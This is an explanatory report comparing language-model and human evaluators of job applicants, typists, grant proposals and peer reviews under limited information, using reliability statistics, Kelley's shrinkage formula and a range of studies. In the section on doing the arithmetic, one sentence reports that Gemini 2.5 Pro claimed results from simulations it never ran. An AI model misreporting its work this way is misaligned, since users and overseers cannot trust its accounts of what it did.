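# How reliable are language models' judgements of people and cases, compared with human evaluators, when information is limited?

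## What is compared when a model and a person judge the same case

Large language models, programs that produce text in reply to written instructions, now score job applicants, grant proposals, exam answers and other cases that only people used to score. Often the only evidence is a short text. For example, a graduate applies for a junior business analyst job with a single paragraph of under 200 words. She mentions group projects "where I used Excel a bit", some basic statistics from her course, her punctuality and her willingness to learn. On a scale from 1 to 5, a recruiter gives the paragraph 2 and a language model gives it 3. The model may be too generous, the recruiter may be too harsh, or the paragraph may be too short for anyone to tell. An employer who wants the model to sort applications without a recruiter reading them needs to know which of these explains the difference.

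The scores and the recruiter are invented, but the paragraph is real. Rilke and Sliwka (2026) had a language model write it for an experiment on how such models rate people, reported in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*. An evaluator is whatever gives a score in such a comparison, either a person or a language model with a fixed prompt. The same model with a different prompt counts as a different evaluator.

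### From a file to a decision

The prompt is the text that tells the model what to do. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual prompt as containing the item to assess, the criteria and sometimes a reference text to compare the item with. The prompt also determines whether the model gets one item at a time, a pair or a whole list. The model returns a score, a label or a ranking, and an explanation if asked.

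*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a typical prompt for CVs. The model has to rate the fit between a CV and a job description with a single number from 1 to 10. The prompt lists things to consider, such as how well the candidate's skills match the job's requirements, and describes five points on the scale. A 10 means a very close match in all key areas, a 5 means the CV meets some of the key requirements, and a 1 means little or no match. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, who work at the freelance marketplace Malt, instead asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the probability that a client would hire a given freelancer, on a ten-point scale where 2.5 means 25% (*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, 2026). They ran each of 172,800 pairings of profile and project three times and took the mean. They acknowledge that the wording may matter, because a model asked for a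 hiring probability might allow for the chance that the freelancer turns the project down, which has nothing to do with how good the freelancer is.

An employer needs a rule to turn scores into decisions, such as inviting everyone at or above a cut-off, or ranking the applicants and inviting the top few. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four models judge the same set of CVs in six formats: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. For each model, they then searched for the cut-off on the 0–100 scale that best reproduced its shortlist-or-reject answers. The cut-off was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, so a score of 60 is a pass for the first two models and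 a fail for the other two. Even the best cut-off reproduced some models' answers poorly. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on shortlisted CVs and on rejected CVs, was 98.7% for Nemotron-3-Ultra but only 78.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A score can also change considerably without changing the decision. When Roy and colleagues removed the evidence for three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, MiniMax-M3's mean score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the CV every time. Comparing only scores would show that the removal affected the model's judgement, while comparing only decisions would show no effect.

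### Four kinds of limited information

Information about a case is limited when it leaves the quality of the case uncertain. This can happen in at least four ways.

The graduate's application is only two hundred words long, so it contains few facts, and a capable applicant who writes carelessly may look much like a weak one.

An accurate sample of someone's performance can still mislead, because performance varies by chance. Rilke and Sliwka reused data from an experiment in which online workers typed out the text from hard-to-read images, ten pages with ten images each. The evaluator learned how many images a worker had got right on one randomly drawn page, but not the page's time limit, which ranged from 17 to 25 seconds. Three correct answers out of ten might come from a poor worker or from a decent one on a hard page. A sensible estimate of the worker's score on the whole job therefore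 lies between 30% and the average for all workers, 42.5%. Statisticians call this adjustment towards the average "shrinkage".

Other files have parts missing. Roy and colleagues created such files by editing CVs. For example, they cut the words about database queries from the CV of a software engineer who needs that skill. In ordinary hiring, an applicant with such a gap may lack the skill or may have forgotten to mention it. A recruiter can call the applicant to ask, but a model that has to return a number from the file alone must treat the gap as either a missing skill or an omission.

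Lastly, there may be no agreed standard for judging a case. Rilke and Sliwka asked a model to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, on a scale where 3 meant "Meets Expectations". Much has been published about these executives, but nobody has settled how to weigh a year's profit against investment in later years, so nobody can say exactly what a 3 is. The base rate, meaning the distribution of quality in the population the case comes from, may also be missing. A recruiter who has read 300 applications for a post knows what an ordinary one looks like. In individual evaluation, where each prompt contains one case, the model has no other cases to compare it with. Joint evaluation, which puts several cases in one prompt, provides a few. The prompt in the typing task gave the base rate, stating that 780 workers had an average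 of 42.5% and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 15.5 points.

One case can have several of these problems at once, as the graduate's does when a model gets it alone. They should still be kept apart because they need different solutions. Nine more pages from the same worker would remove most of the doubt about that worker, but nine more newspaper articles about a chief executive would not clarify what "Meets Expectations" means.

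### Agreement, reliability and validity

Suppose a recruiter and two models score four applications from 1 to 5. The numbers are invented.

| Application | Recruiter | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Model 1 scores every application one point higher than the recruiter does, so it ranks them in the same order. Its correlation with the recruiter, which measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together, is 1, even though the two never give an application the same score. Model 2 has the same average score as the recruiter, but its correlation with the recruiter is 0.

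How closely a model matches the recruiter depends on the decision rule. If the employer invites the best two, the recruiter and Model 1 both choose C and D, while Model 2 chooses C and A. If the employer invites everyone with a 4 or more, the recruiter chooses only D, Model 1 chooses C and D, and Model 2 chooses only C. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for ratings of photographs: a consistent order is enough to pick out the highest and lowest, but a preset cut-off requires the scores themselves to match.

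Agreement is how closely two evaluators' scores match. A common measure for it is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of cases on which two evaluators give the same score and $P_e$ the share on which they would do so by luck, given how often each of them uses each score. For the recruiter and Model 1, $P_o$ is 0. They have three scores in common (2, 3 and 4), and each uses each of these a quarter of the time, so $P_e = 3 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = 0.1875$. Kappa comes to about −0.23, worse than chance, for two evaluators with a perfect correlation. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) accordingly puts models through two tests, one for correlation with the human scores and a separate one for kappa. Many studies stop after the correlation. Stolarova, Wolf and colleagues (2014), in *How to assess and compare inter-rater reliability, agreement and correlation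 of ratings*, found this habit in research on small children's vocabulary, where authors had repeatedly claimed that parents and teachers agreed on the strength of correlations alone.

A lenient evaluator consistently scores all cases higher than other evaluators do, and a severe one scores them lower. These terms are relative, so the difference between Model 1's scores and the recruiter's can be described as either leniency in the model or severity in the recruiter.

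Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between cases}}{\text{variance between cases} + \text{error variance}}.$$

Reliability is easy to misread because it depends on how much the applications differ as well as on the evaluator's scoring error. Suppose the error variance is 0.5. In a mixed pile with a variance of 1.5 between applications, reliability is 0.75. Among finalists who are all rather good, the variance between applications might be 0.5, and reliability drops to 0.5 even though the evaluator's scoring error hasn't changed.

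*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how strongly a standard reliability coefficient can depend on how varied the judged answers are. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists, and its verdicts gave a coefficient of 0.522. Error-free verdicts gave 0.523, so readers could learn almost nothing about the model from the middling figure. In a simulation that held the error rate at the model's actual 4.72%, changing only how varied the answers were moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A mistake that the evaluator repeats throughout one answer can also raise the coefficient, because it affects the calculation in the same way as a real feature of that answer.

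Validity is how well scores track the quality or outcome they are meant to measure. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) note in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that it requires a criterion external to the scores. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three models with three human annotators on the quality of legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with one another far more than the people did, but even the model closest to the human ranking, GPT-5.5, had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with it. The paper rightly concludes that the models were consistent with a pattern of their own, and that "reliability is not validity". The result rules out treating these models as substitutes for those annotators, but it does not show whose scores were better, because the models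 were measured against the people's scores and the people had trouble agreeing among themselves.

### Three reference standards

Whatever researchers check a score against is the reference standard, and in practice they have three to choose from.

The most common standard of comparison is a set of other human scores. It can show whether a model would reproduce the judgements of an organisation's own people, which is often what the organisation wants to know, but not whether those judgements are right. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) treats the average reviewer score as the correct answer, while acknowledging that nobody can know how good reviewers are at finding the best proposals. Individual reviewers' scores for the same proposal are often only weakly related. Averaging them cancels some of the chance differences but does not reduce a prejudice that most reviewers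 share. The model and the people may also have done different tasks. Chehbouni and colleagues examined a well-known collection of human scores for news summaries, for which annotators had compared five summaries side by side on a scale from 1 to 5. Later papers tested models against these scores but showed them one or two summaries at a time, used scales such as 1–3 or 1–100, and defined fluency differently or not at all.

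An experimenter can instead set the quality in advance, which makes it possible to say whether a score is wrong, and by how much. Rilke and Sliwka instructed GPT-5-mini to write applications at five levels, from the bottom 20% to the top 20%. The graduate's paragraph was written for the bottom level, a 1, so the recruiter's 2 and the model's 3 are both too high. This standard has two weaknesses. The levels depend on what GPT-5-mini produces when asked for a strong or weak application, and another run of the same model scored the results. The applicants are also not real, so their scores cannot be compared with how well they later do the job. Roy and colleagues guarded against part of the first problem by asking 15 experts from the relevant professions to check the intended order of their edited CVs; average agreement was 81%.

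The remaining standard is an outcome, such as how well the person performs once in the job. This comes nearest to what an employer cares about, but outcomes take time to observe and depend on much besides the applicant, and applicants whom the employer turned down have no job performance to measure. Records of behaviour, such as clicks and applications, are easier to obtain. However, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), which reviewed 40 works on recruitment software, found that these records mix up whether someone was visible, whether they were interested and whether they were qualified. The typing experiment is a rare case in which the outcome was available, because the worker's result on all ten pages was on record while the evaluator saw one.

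When a model and a person disagree, we therefore can't tell which of them is wrong without a stated reference standard. In the table, Model 1 scores every application one point higher than the recruiter does. If a researcher had written applications A to D to levels 2, 3, 4 and 5, Model 1 would be right every time and the recruiter would be one point too low. If the levels had been 1, 2, 3 and 4, the recruiter would be right and Model 1 would show score inflation, meaning scores systematically higher than a stated reference standard.

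### The same file for both

A recruiter may have met the applicant, or may know that one local college marks much harder than another. If the recruiter judges the applicant more accurately than a model that had only the CV, this extra knowledge may explain the whole difference.

Differences in available information have long complicated comparisons between experts and formulas. Researchers have known since the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954 that even very simple formulas often predict better than experts do. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) contrasts this with the fact that people often have information that is not in the formula's data. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes a case where an expert sees two facts and the algorithm sees only one. The expert can handle both facts badly and predict worse overall, but still make predictions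 containing information that no algorithm could extract from the single fact. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, call this extra information "side information". In their data, algorithms often did better on average, while human judgement improved the predictions for some cases.

A fair test of judgement gives the model and the person the same file, instructions, scale and base rate. Rilke and Sliwka's typing task comes close. The model received the task description, a worker's result on one page, the average and spread of all workers' results, and the instruction given to human supervisors to match their rating to the percentage correct over all ten pages. The supervisors also had a chart of the distribution, which does not appear in the prompt printed in the paper. Hoffmann and colleagues propose to show human recruiters the same artificial profiles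 that their model scored, but have not yet done so.

A model and a person given the same file can still bring different background knowledge to it. In the chief executive study, the prompt contained only a name, a company, a year and a scale, so anything else behind the rating had to come from the model's training data. An employer may also have good reason to run an unequal comparison, in which recruiters have more information than the model. If its recruiters always telephone applicants before rejecting them, the model would replace both the reading of the file and the call, and a comparison based on the file alone would leave out the call, which may be the most valuable part.

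## The best judgement possible from thin evidence

Giving a recruiter and a model the same file makes their scores comparable but doesn't establish the right score. Some thin files do have a right score, which is the estimate with the smallest average error. To find it, an evaluator needs the result in the file, the population average and the reliability of the result. The typing experiment provides the first two and enough information to estimate the third, so it allows an unusually clean test of people and models.

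### How far to move from the average

Suppose that workers' true results over the whole job have an average $m$, and that a single page has a reliability of $r$, so that a share $r$ of the variation between page results comes from real differences between workers and the rest from chance. If a worker's page is 10 points below the average and $r$ is 0.5, bad luck typically accounts for 5 of those points. The best estimate therefore starts at the average and goes only part of the way to the signal $s$:

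$$\text{estimate} = m + r(s - m) = r \times s + (1 - r) \times m.$$

Psychologists who study tests call this Kelley's formula. Bayes' rule, which is used to revise an expectation when new evidence arrives, gives the same result when true quality and error both follow normal distributions. "Best" here means having the smallest average squared error the evidence allows.

With the typing task's average of 42.5 and standard deviation of 15.5, the formula gives these estimates as the page gets noisier:

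| Reliability of the page | Estimate after 30% correct | Estimate after 80% correct | Standard deviation of all estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no noise) | 30.0 | 80.0 | 15.5 |
| 0.75 | 33.1 | 70.6 | 13.4 |
| 0.50 | 36.3 | 61.3 | 11.0 |
| 0.25 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.00 (pure noise) | 42.5 | 42.5 | 0.0 |

So a 36 for a worker who got 30% right on a noisy page isn't generous, and a 61 for one who got 80% right isn't severe. The last column shows that good estimates move closer together as the evidence gets thinner, so bunched scores don't prove that an evaluator suspected of centrality has made a mistake. If scores from thin files spread as widely as true quality does, the evaluator is reading too much into the files.

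### One page out of ten

Kusterer and Sliwka collected the human ratings in 2019 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, for *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations* (2023). After 780 people had done the typing, another group acted as supervisors. Each tried two sample pages of the task and then rated one worker from 0 to 100. Rilke and Sliwka took the 260 human ratings from two of the experiment's six conditions. The supervisor saw one page in both conditions, but the rating set the worker's bonus in only one of them. Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate the same 260 workers, once with the sentence about the bonus in the prompt and once without it.

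An evaluator can roughly estimate how reliable a page is, although the instructions did not state it. If a worker gets 42.5% of images right on average, the percentage on a ten-image page has a variance from chance of about $100^2 \times 0.425 \times 0.575 / 10 \approx 244$. The variance between workers is $15.5^2 \approx 240$. So about half of the variation between pages comes from real differences between workers, if we ignore the different time limits.

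Rilke and Sliwka fitted straight lines to the ratings, with the page result as a percentage:

| Evaluator | Fitted line | Rating for 3 correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 20.2 + 0.525 × signal | 36.0 |
| People, no bonus at stake | 18.3 + 0.573 × signal | 35.5 |
| People, rating sets the bonus | 28.0 + 0.573 × signal | 45.2 |

The model's slope of 0.525 is close to the rough estimate of one half. Its intercept of 20.2 also fits Kelley's formula, under which the intercept should equal $(1 - r) \times m$. Dividing 20.2 by $1 - 0.525 = 0.475$ gives 42.5, the population average in the prompt. Rilke and Sliwka also fitted a line that predicts workers' true results from their page results, and the model's ratings lie close to that line.

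The average supervisor did almost as well when no bonus was at stake. The same division gives a population average of 42.9 for people, and their slope is only slightly steeper than the model's. As a group, these supervisors gave the base rate about the right weight, which is better than the psychological literature might suggest. As *CogBias* (2026) recounts, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in 1973 that people making predictions tend to rely on how typical a case looks and neglect the base rate.

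Individual supervisors did much worse. The page result and the presence of a bonus together explain 27.4% of the variation in their ratings (R²), and 99.4% of the variation in the model's. A supervisor's rating was typically about 22 points away from the human line. Without a bonus, the supervisors' ratings had a variance of 638, compared with 243 for the workers' true results and what would be about 130 for ideal estimates.

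In the condition without a bonus, this scatter made the human ratings, taken at face value, less accurate than assuming that every worker was average. Kusterer and Sliwka report an average squared error of 543 for the ratings, while a supervisor who ignored the page and gave everyone 42.5 would have had an average squared error of about 243. The ratings did contain some information about who was better, which a constant score cannot.

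Rilke and Sliwka measured accuracy by the distance between a rating and the worker's true result on all ten pages. After adjusting for how misleading each page was, they found the model's error was 8.9 points smaller than the human error without a bonus and 12.6 points smaller with one. The difference between these two gaps is significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence that the model's advantage is larger with a bonus is weaker than the evidence that it has an advantage.

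The comparison favours the model in one respect, because these supervisors earned no more for accurate ratings. Kusterer and Sliwka did pay supervisors for accuracy in other conditions. When there was no bonus for the worker, paying for accuracy reduced the variance of ratings from 638 to 427 and the average squared error by about 100, although the fall in error was not statistically significant. The error would still be well above 243 after that fall, so better incentives might have narrowed the gap between people and the model but probably wouldn't have closed it.

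A model can estimate a worker's performance well and still lose information when it converts that estimate to a rating. Rilke and Sliwka also asked GPT-5-mini to rate the typists from 1 ("Unsatisfactory") to 5 ("Outstanding"), and 56.5% of them received the middle rating, "Meets Expectations". When the five points stood for fifths of the workforce instead, the ratings no longer clustered in the middle, even though the model still saw one worker per prompt and had the same facts about each. An evaluator who knows the average and the spread can tell whether a worker belongs in the bottom fifth, but not how far below average "Needs Improvement" begins. In the paper's other two studies, where the prompts contained no population figures, the same model's ratings tended to be too high.

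### When the rating decides someone's pay

People whose rating set a bonus gave 45 to a worker whose best estimate was 36. Each extra rating point earned the worker two cents, which the researchers paid, so generosity cost the supervisor nothing. To explain such ratings, Kusterer and Sliwka adapt a model by the economists Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel, in which a supervisor cares about both accuracy and the worker's welfare. The supervisor's preferred rating is then

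$$\text{rating} = r \times s + (1 - r) \times m + \frac{c \times b}{k},$$

where $c$ is how much the supervisor cares about the worker's payoff, $b$ is what a rating point is worth to the worker and $k$ is how much the supervisor cares about accuracy.

The last term does not depend on the signal, so a bonus should raise the ratings of good and bad workers equally. Consistent with this, the bonus added 9.7 points and had no detectable effect on the slope. Paying supervisors for accuracy raises $k$, which should reduce leniency. Leniency fell by about two thirds, even though an error of 20 points cost the supervisor only 16 cents.

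Another failed prediction was that supervisors who shared more money with strangers in a separate task would respond more strongly to the bonus, because their $c$ is higher. Kusterer and Sliwka found no evidence of this. These supervisors did spend more time on the rating and make smaller errors, so caring about the worker seems to make people more careful as well as kinder.

An employer could subtract the 9.7 points if every supervisor added the same amount, but supervisors differ in generosity. An employer who sees only the ratings can't tell whether a high one reflects a generous supervisor or a good worker. The ratings explained 18% of the variation in workers' true results without a bonus and 7.5% with one. Ratings that followed Kelley's formula would explain a share equal to the reliability of a page, about half.

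The bonus sentence changed GPT-5-mini's ratings by less than a tenth of a point, which is an advantage in a task like this one. However, the sentence only stated a payment formula, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would treat a file in which someone pleads for a good rating.

### Doing the arithmetic

The typing task was numerical, its prompt gave the base rate, and Rilke and Sliwka tested a single small model. A CV isn't numerical and doesn't come with a base rate, and an employer may well use a different model.

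Other models can also do the arithmetic if they work through it before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented fictional families of proteins and gave models the starting probability of each family and the exact rules behind each measurement. None of the five models updated correctly when it had to answer immediately. On average, they ended up giving the true family a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner would. Three of the models had a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering, and with it switched on they came close to the exact answer. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, so its results in the typing task fit this pattern.

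In a harder version, no simple formula gave the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified simulation as the method to use, but reported results from simulations it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it came close to the ideal.

Numerical results are less consistent when the model has to infer the noise from past data. Two papers used a forecasting game in which each value in a series keeps a fixed share of the previous value's distance from the average. The best forecast again shrinks the latest value toward the average, with that share in place of $r$. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), advanced large models made forecasts as if they had the share about right. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), the model overreacted to recent values in all six versions of the game, and it overreacted most in the versions that called for the most shrinkage. The second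 paper's prompt made the model start each forecast from the latest value, which may have contributed to the overreaction.

### Weighing evidence in other forms

To apply Kelley's formula, an evaluator must first judge how much weight the evidence deserves. One head in two coin tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a 50% chance of heads, but the next few tosses should change the first estimate far more than the second. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this distinction. Nine models received evidence about a coin, then the results of sixteen new tosses. The researchers used the change in each model's answer to calculate how many tosses the model had treated the original evidence as being worth.

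An ideal observer would give 64 old tosses the weight of 64 tosses. The models gave them the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when the prompt listed every toss, and of 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The smaller models gave a summary about the same weight whether it covered 8 tosses or 64. The largest model (397 billion parameters) was no closer to 64 than the smallest (8 billion). But when the models first wrote out the counts, they gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. If the same weakness affects judgements of people, a manager's summary of eight shifts could carry as much weight as a summary of sixty-four. Li and colleagues tested only coins, but their remedy of making the model write down the amount of evidence first would be easy to try.

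Evidence given in words is harder to weigh, because usually nobody knows how much a sentence should change an estimate. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models for the probability of a statement before and after they saw a new sentence that human annotators had marked as strengthening or weakening it. For all 15 combinations of model and settings, the estimates moved on average in the direction the annotators had marked, by 16 to 29 percentage points. The annotators recorded only the direction, so Jhang doesn't say whether the changes were too large or too small. In 13 of the 15 combinations, the change was 2 to 9 points smaller when the sentence began with "Someone said that" than when the prompt presented it as something learned.

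Giving hearsay somewhat less weight is sensible, and an evaluator reading a reference letter should probably do so. But in several combinations, wording the evidence as someone's report also made the model change its judgement in the wrong direction more often. Doubts about a source justify a smaller change in judgement, but not normally a change in the opposite direction.

There are other signs that models weigh verbal evidence badly. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested models as jurors. The large models' beliefs correlated moderately with Bayesian ones, but their conviction rates dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, although the order should make no difference. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), which Jhang also describes, people and eight reasoning models rated 210 everyday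 inferences from 0 to 100. People used the whole scale, while the models rarely gave values near the middle, and a larger reasoning budget made no significant difference. An evaluator that treats weak verbal evidence this way will move its estimates too little towards the average.

### When nobody supplies the base rate

Most files don't include a population average, so the evaluator has to supply one. Vitali and Banaji (2026) studied this in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, using two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In their scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the chance that each person was the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of the pair had recently performed surgery. The models also stated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery.

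The models' second estimates, like people's, were close to what Bayes' rule gives from their own figures. But the test shows little about whether the models would give a base rate the right weight when the evidence is ambiguous, because in at least 99% of trials they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. Anyone who believes that should be certain that the surgeon is the doctor, whatever the base rate.

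When evidence is ambiguous, the quality of the model's base rates matters. *OpenEstimate* (2025) tested leading models on estimating 178 real-world statistics, with a stated uncertainty for each. The models' estimates were often no better than estimates from a handful of real observations, but combining the models' estimates with data still tended to be more accurate than using the data alone.

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, had models supply starting values for statistical predictions from small samples. On 18 additional problems that they selected by fixed rules, these values helped with six and hurt with four. An employer may not be able to cancel such errors by asking several times or asking several models. In these tests, the errors of different runs and of models from two companies had correlations above 0.9, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate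 than a single answer.

Even with accurate base rates, an evaluator must choose which population to place a person in. Suppose one group of workers averages 50% and another 35%, and that a page has a reliability of 0.525 in both. Two workers who each get 30% right would receive estimates of 39.5% and 32.4%, only because their groups differ. Kelley's formula minimises the average error for whichever population the evaluator chooses, but it doesn't determine whether the choice is fair. Vitali and Banaji's models used the sexes' different base rates themselves but then condemned a hypothetical person who had reasoned in the same way.

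A wrong base rate does the most damage when evidence is thin, because the formula gives the base rate a weight of $1 - r$. Suppose an evaluator weighs the typing page correctly but assumes that workers average 60% instead of 42.5%. The worker with 3 correct out of 10 then gets 44, about what a supervisor who is generous with the bonus would give. An employer who sees only that score can't tell whether the evaluator was kind or mistaken about the average worker.

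## What models rely on when information is missing

When a file doesn't include a base rate, the evaluator has to rely on something else, and the score doesn't show what that was. Researchers can find out by editing the file and recording how the score changes.

### Judging a review without the paper

One way to study what a model relies on when information is missing is to ask it about a text while withholding what the text describes. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) used this method with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, on ten kinds of source material, including 100 papers from the machine learning conference ICLR. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 30 reviews of each paper. Some instructions asked for an accurate review, in the usual style or an altered one, and others asked for a review that distorted the paper or took little effort. The same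 model then compared the reviews two at a time and picked the better one. One version of the prompt included the paper and the other left it out.

Robertson and Koyejo summarise the choices with Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\text{average for good-faith reviews} - \text{average for distorted or low-effort reviews}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

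The judge slightly preferred the good-faith reviews when it had the source (d = 0.26), but strongly preferred the distorted and low-effort reviews when it didn't (d = −1.69).

Ignorance alone doesn't explain a figure like that. A judge that can't check a review against the paper should do about as well as chance, which would put d near 0. A large negative value means that the judge relied on some feature that the bad reviews had more often. The share of comparisons that each type of review won gives a clue to what it was:

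| Type of review | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, usual style | 0.909 | 0.698 |
| Misdescribes the paper's method | 0.913 | 0.615 |
| Misdescribes the paper's results | 0.750 | 0.565 |
| Low effort | 0.777 | 0.539 |
| Report by a real ICLR reviewer | 0.383 | 0.436 |

When the judge didn't have the source, reviews that misdescribed the method did as well as accurate ones, as expected when nothing in the prompt shows which are true. Accurate reviews in the usual style won nine out of ten comparisons, so the good-faith group must have lost because its accurate reviews in an altered style pulled down the average. The judge apparently favoured texts that looked like normal, well-made reviews.

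Adding the source raised d in all ten tasks. For summaries of news articles, d rose from 0.72 to 3.55. The source helped the judge least in absolute terms in peer review, where d rose only slightly above zero. A paper is about twenty times as long as its review, and a judge has to understand the paper to notice that a review gets the method wrong.

Robertson and Koyejo also asked the same model a narrower question, whether two reviews seemed to be about the same paper. Scores based on its answers favoured the good-faith reviews (d = 1.82), although the model still hadn't seen the paper. So the model could pick up specific details that two reviews shared, but it didn't use them well when asked which review was better. However, when the researchers used the narrower question to tell accurate pairs of reviews from pairs with a bad one, they were right only about 54% of the time, compared with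 50% for guessing.

The judge without a source was also affected by changes that don't alter meaning. When it judged summaries of Reddit posts, changing the case of every fifth character moved d from 0.05 to −0.95. GPT-4o-mini is weak by current standards. Newer models may be harder to mislead this way, but they still can't check a claim against a document they don't have.

### The summary or the whole proposal

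Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, found no clear difference between how well models judged grant proposals from the full text and from the summary. They used 142 applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1994, which are public under Swedish law. Six medium-sized models scored the research question, the methods and the applicant's competence from 0 to 4, both from the title and summary alone and with the main text added. The researchers averaged each model's scores over five runs on each text.

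The models' overall scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores. The highest for a single model was 0.33, which Google's Gemma 3 27B reached from titles and summaries alone. In the 26 cases where two expert panels had scored the same application, their scores had a correlation of 0.62. The paper's abstract states that Gemma's figure is 56% of the correlation between reviewers, but 0.33 is 53% of 0.62. The conclusion gives 56% for the average of all the models over both kinds of text, which seems correct.

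The correlation of 0.62 between panels is uncertain, because it is based on 26 proposals and has a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.81. Sandström and Thelwall expect individual reviewers to agree less than panels do. A model's scores could correlate with one panel's scores more strongly than 0.62. Because each panel adds its own error, an evaluator who knew exactly what the two panels had in common would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.62} \approx 0.79$ with one panel's scores, well above what the models achieved.

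These panels are also an awkward reference standard because a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce a difference in how they scored men and women. Wennerås and Wold studied the same applications in 1997 and found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores.

One possible reason the main text added so little is that the models were mostly responding to the topic and the type of method, which the summary already contains. Sandström and Thelwall call the scores "pattern-based guesses" for this reason. In the terms of Kelley's formula, such a model places the proposal in a category and gives it a score close to the category's average. Its scores can correlate positively with expert scores, because experts rate some topics and methods higher than others, but it can't pick out an unusually good proposal on an ordinary topic.

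Another is that the missing information wasn't in the main text either. A fellowship goes to a person, and reviewers in a small national research community may well have known the applicants or their supervisors. The models got a text without the applicant's personal information, but the prompt still asked them to score the applicant's competence. They gave a score even when they had only a title and a summary.

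Long texts are also harder to use. The models agreed with one another more when they had only the summary, and Llama Scout rarely produced valid scores from the full text. More text should improve a judgement when it contains the evidence the judgement depends on and the evaluator can find it. The ICLR papers contained the evidence needed to judge a review, but the Swedish proposals may have lacked the evidence needed to score them, and the models may have been unable to find what relevant evidence there was.

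### Which flaws models notice

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in real proposals to test what a model overlooks, which correlations with expert scores don't show. They obtained six computer science proposals written for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, and made 42 kinds of damaging change. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, reviewed the altered proposals. Three other models then checked whether each review criticised the planted flaw or an obvious consequence of it, giving half credit for partial answers. A person also marked 50 of the cases, and two of the three models agreed with the person on all of them.

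The reviews caught 21.2% of the flaws. The rate depended heavily on what the researchers had damaged:

| Aspect | Examples of the damage | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funding call | Changing the call's aims or adding a new theme to it | 0.41 |
| Funding | Inflating costs, removing their justification | 0.33 |
| Timeline | Running past the call's time limit, putting milestones in the wrong order | 0.21 |
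| Impact | Removing expected outcomes, naming irrelevant partners | 0.15 |
| Competence of the team | Removing key staff or evidence of skills | 0.10 |
| Clarity | Removing definitions, figures and details of the method | 0.06 |

Thorne and colleagues report the highest and lowest scores; the other four follow from their counts.

Detection was best when one part of the prompt contradicted another. When the researchers added a new cross-cutting theme to the funding call, so that the proposal no longer met it, the detection score was 0.70. Thorne and colleagues suggest that models learn in training what a funding call looks like and detect departures from that pattern. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt contained both the call and the proposal, and comparing them was enough to find the problem.

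The model did worst when the damage was mainly an omission. In one example, an exact number of survey participants and countries became "many participants" in "several countries". In another, a team member's description lost the sentence about the technical skills the project needed. The reviews never mentioned undefined acronyms or missing connecting phrases, although human reviewers of the original proposals had complained about unexplained acronyms. Thorne and colleagues think that the model infers the meaning of an unexplained term from its context and so doesn't detect that the explanation is missing.

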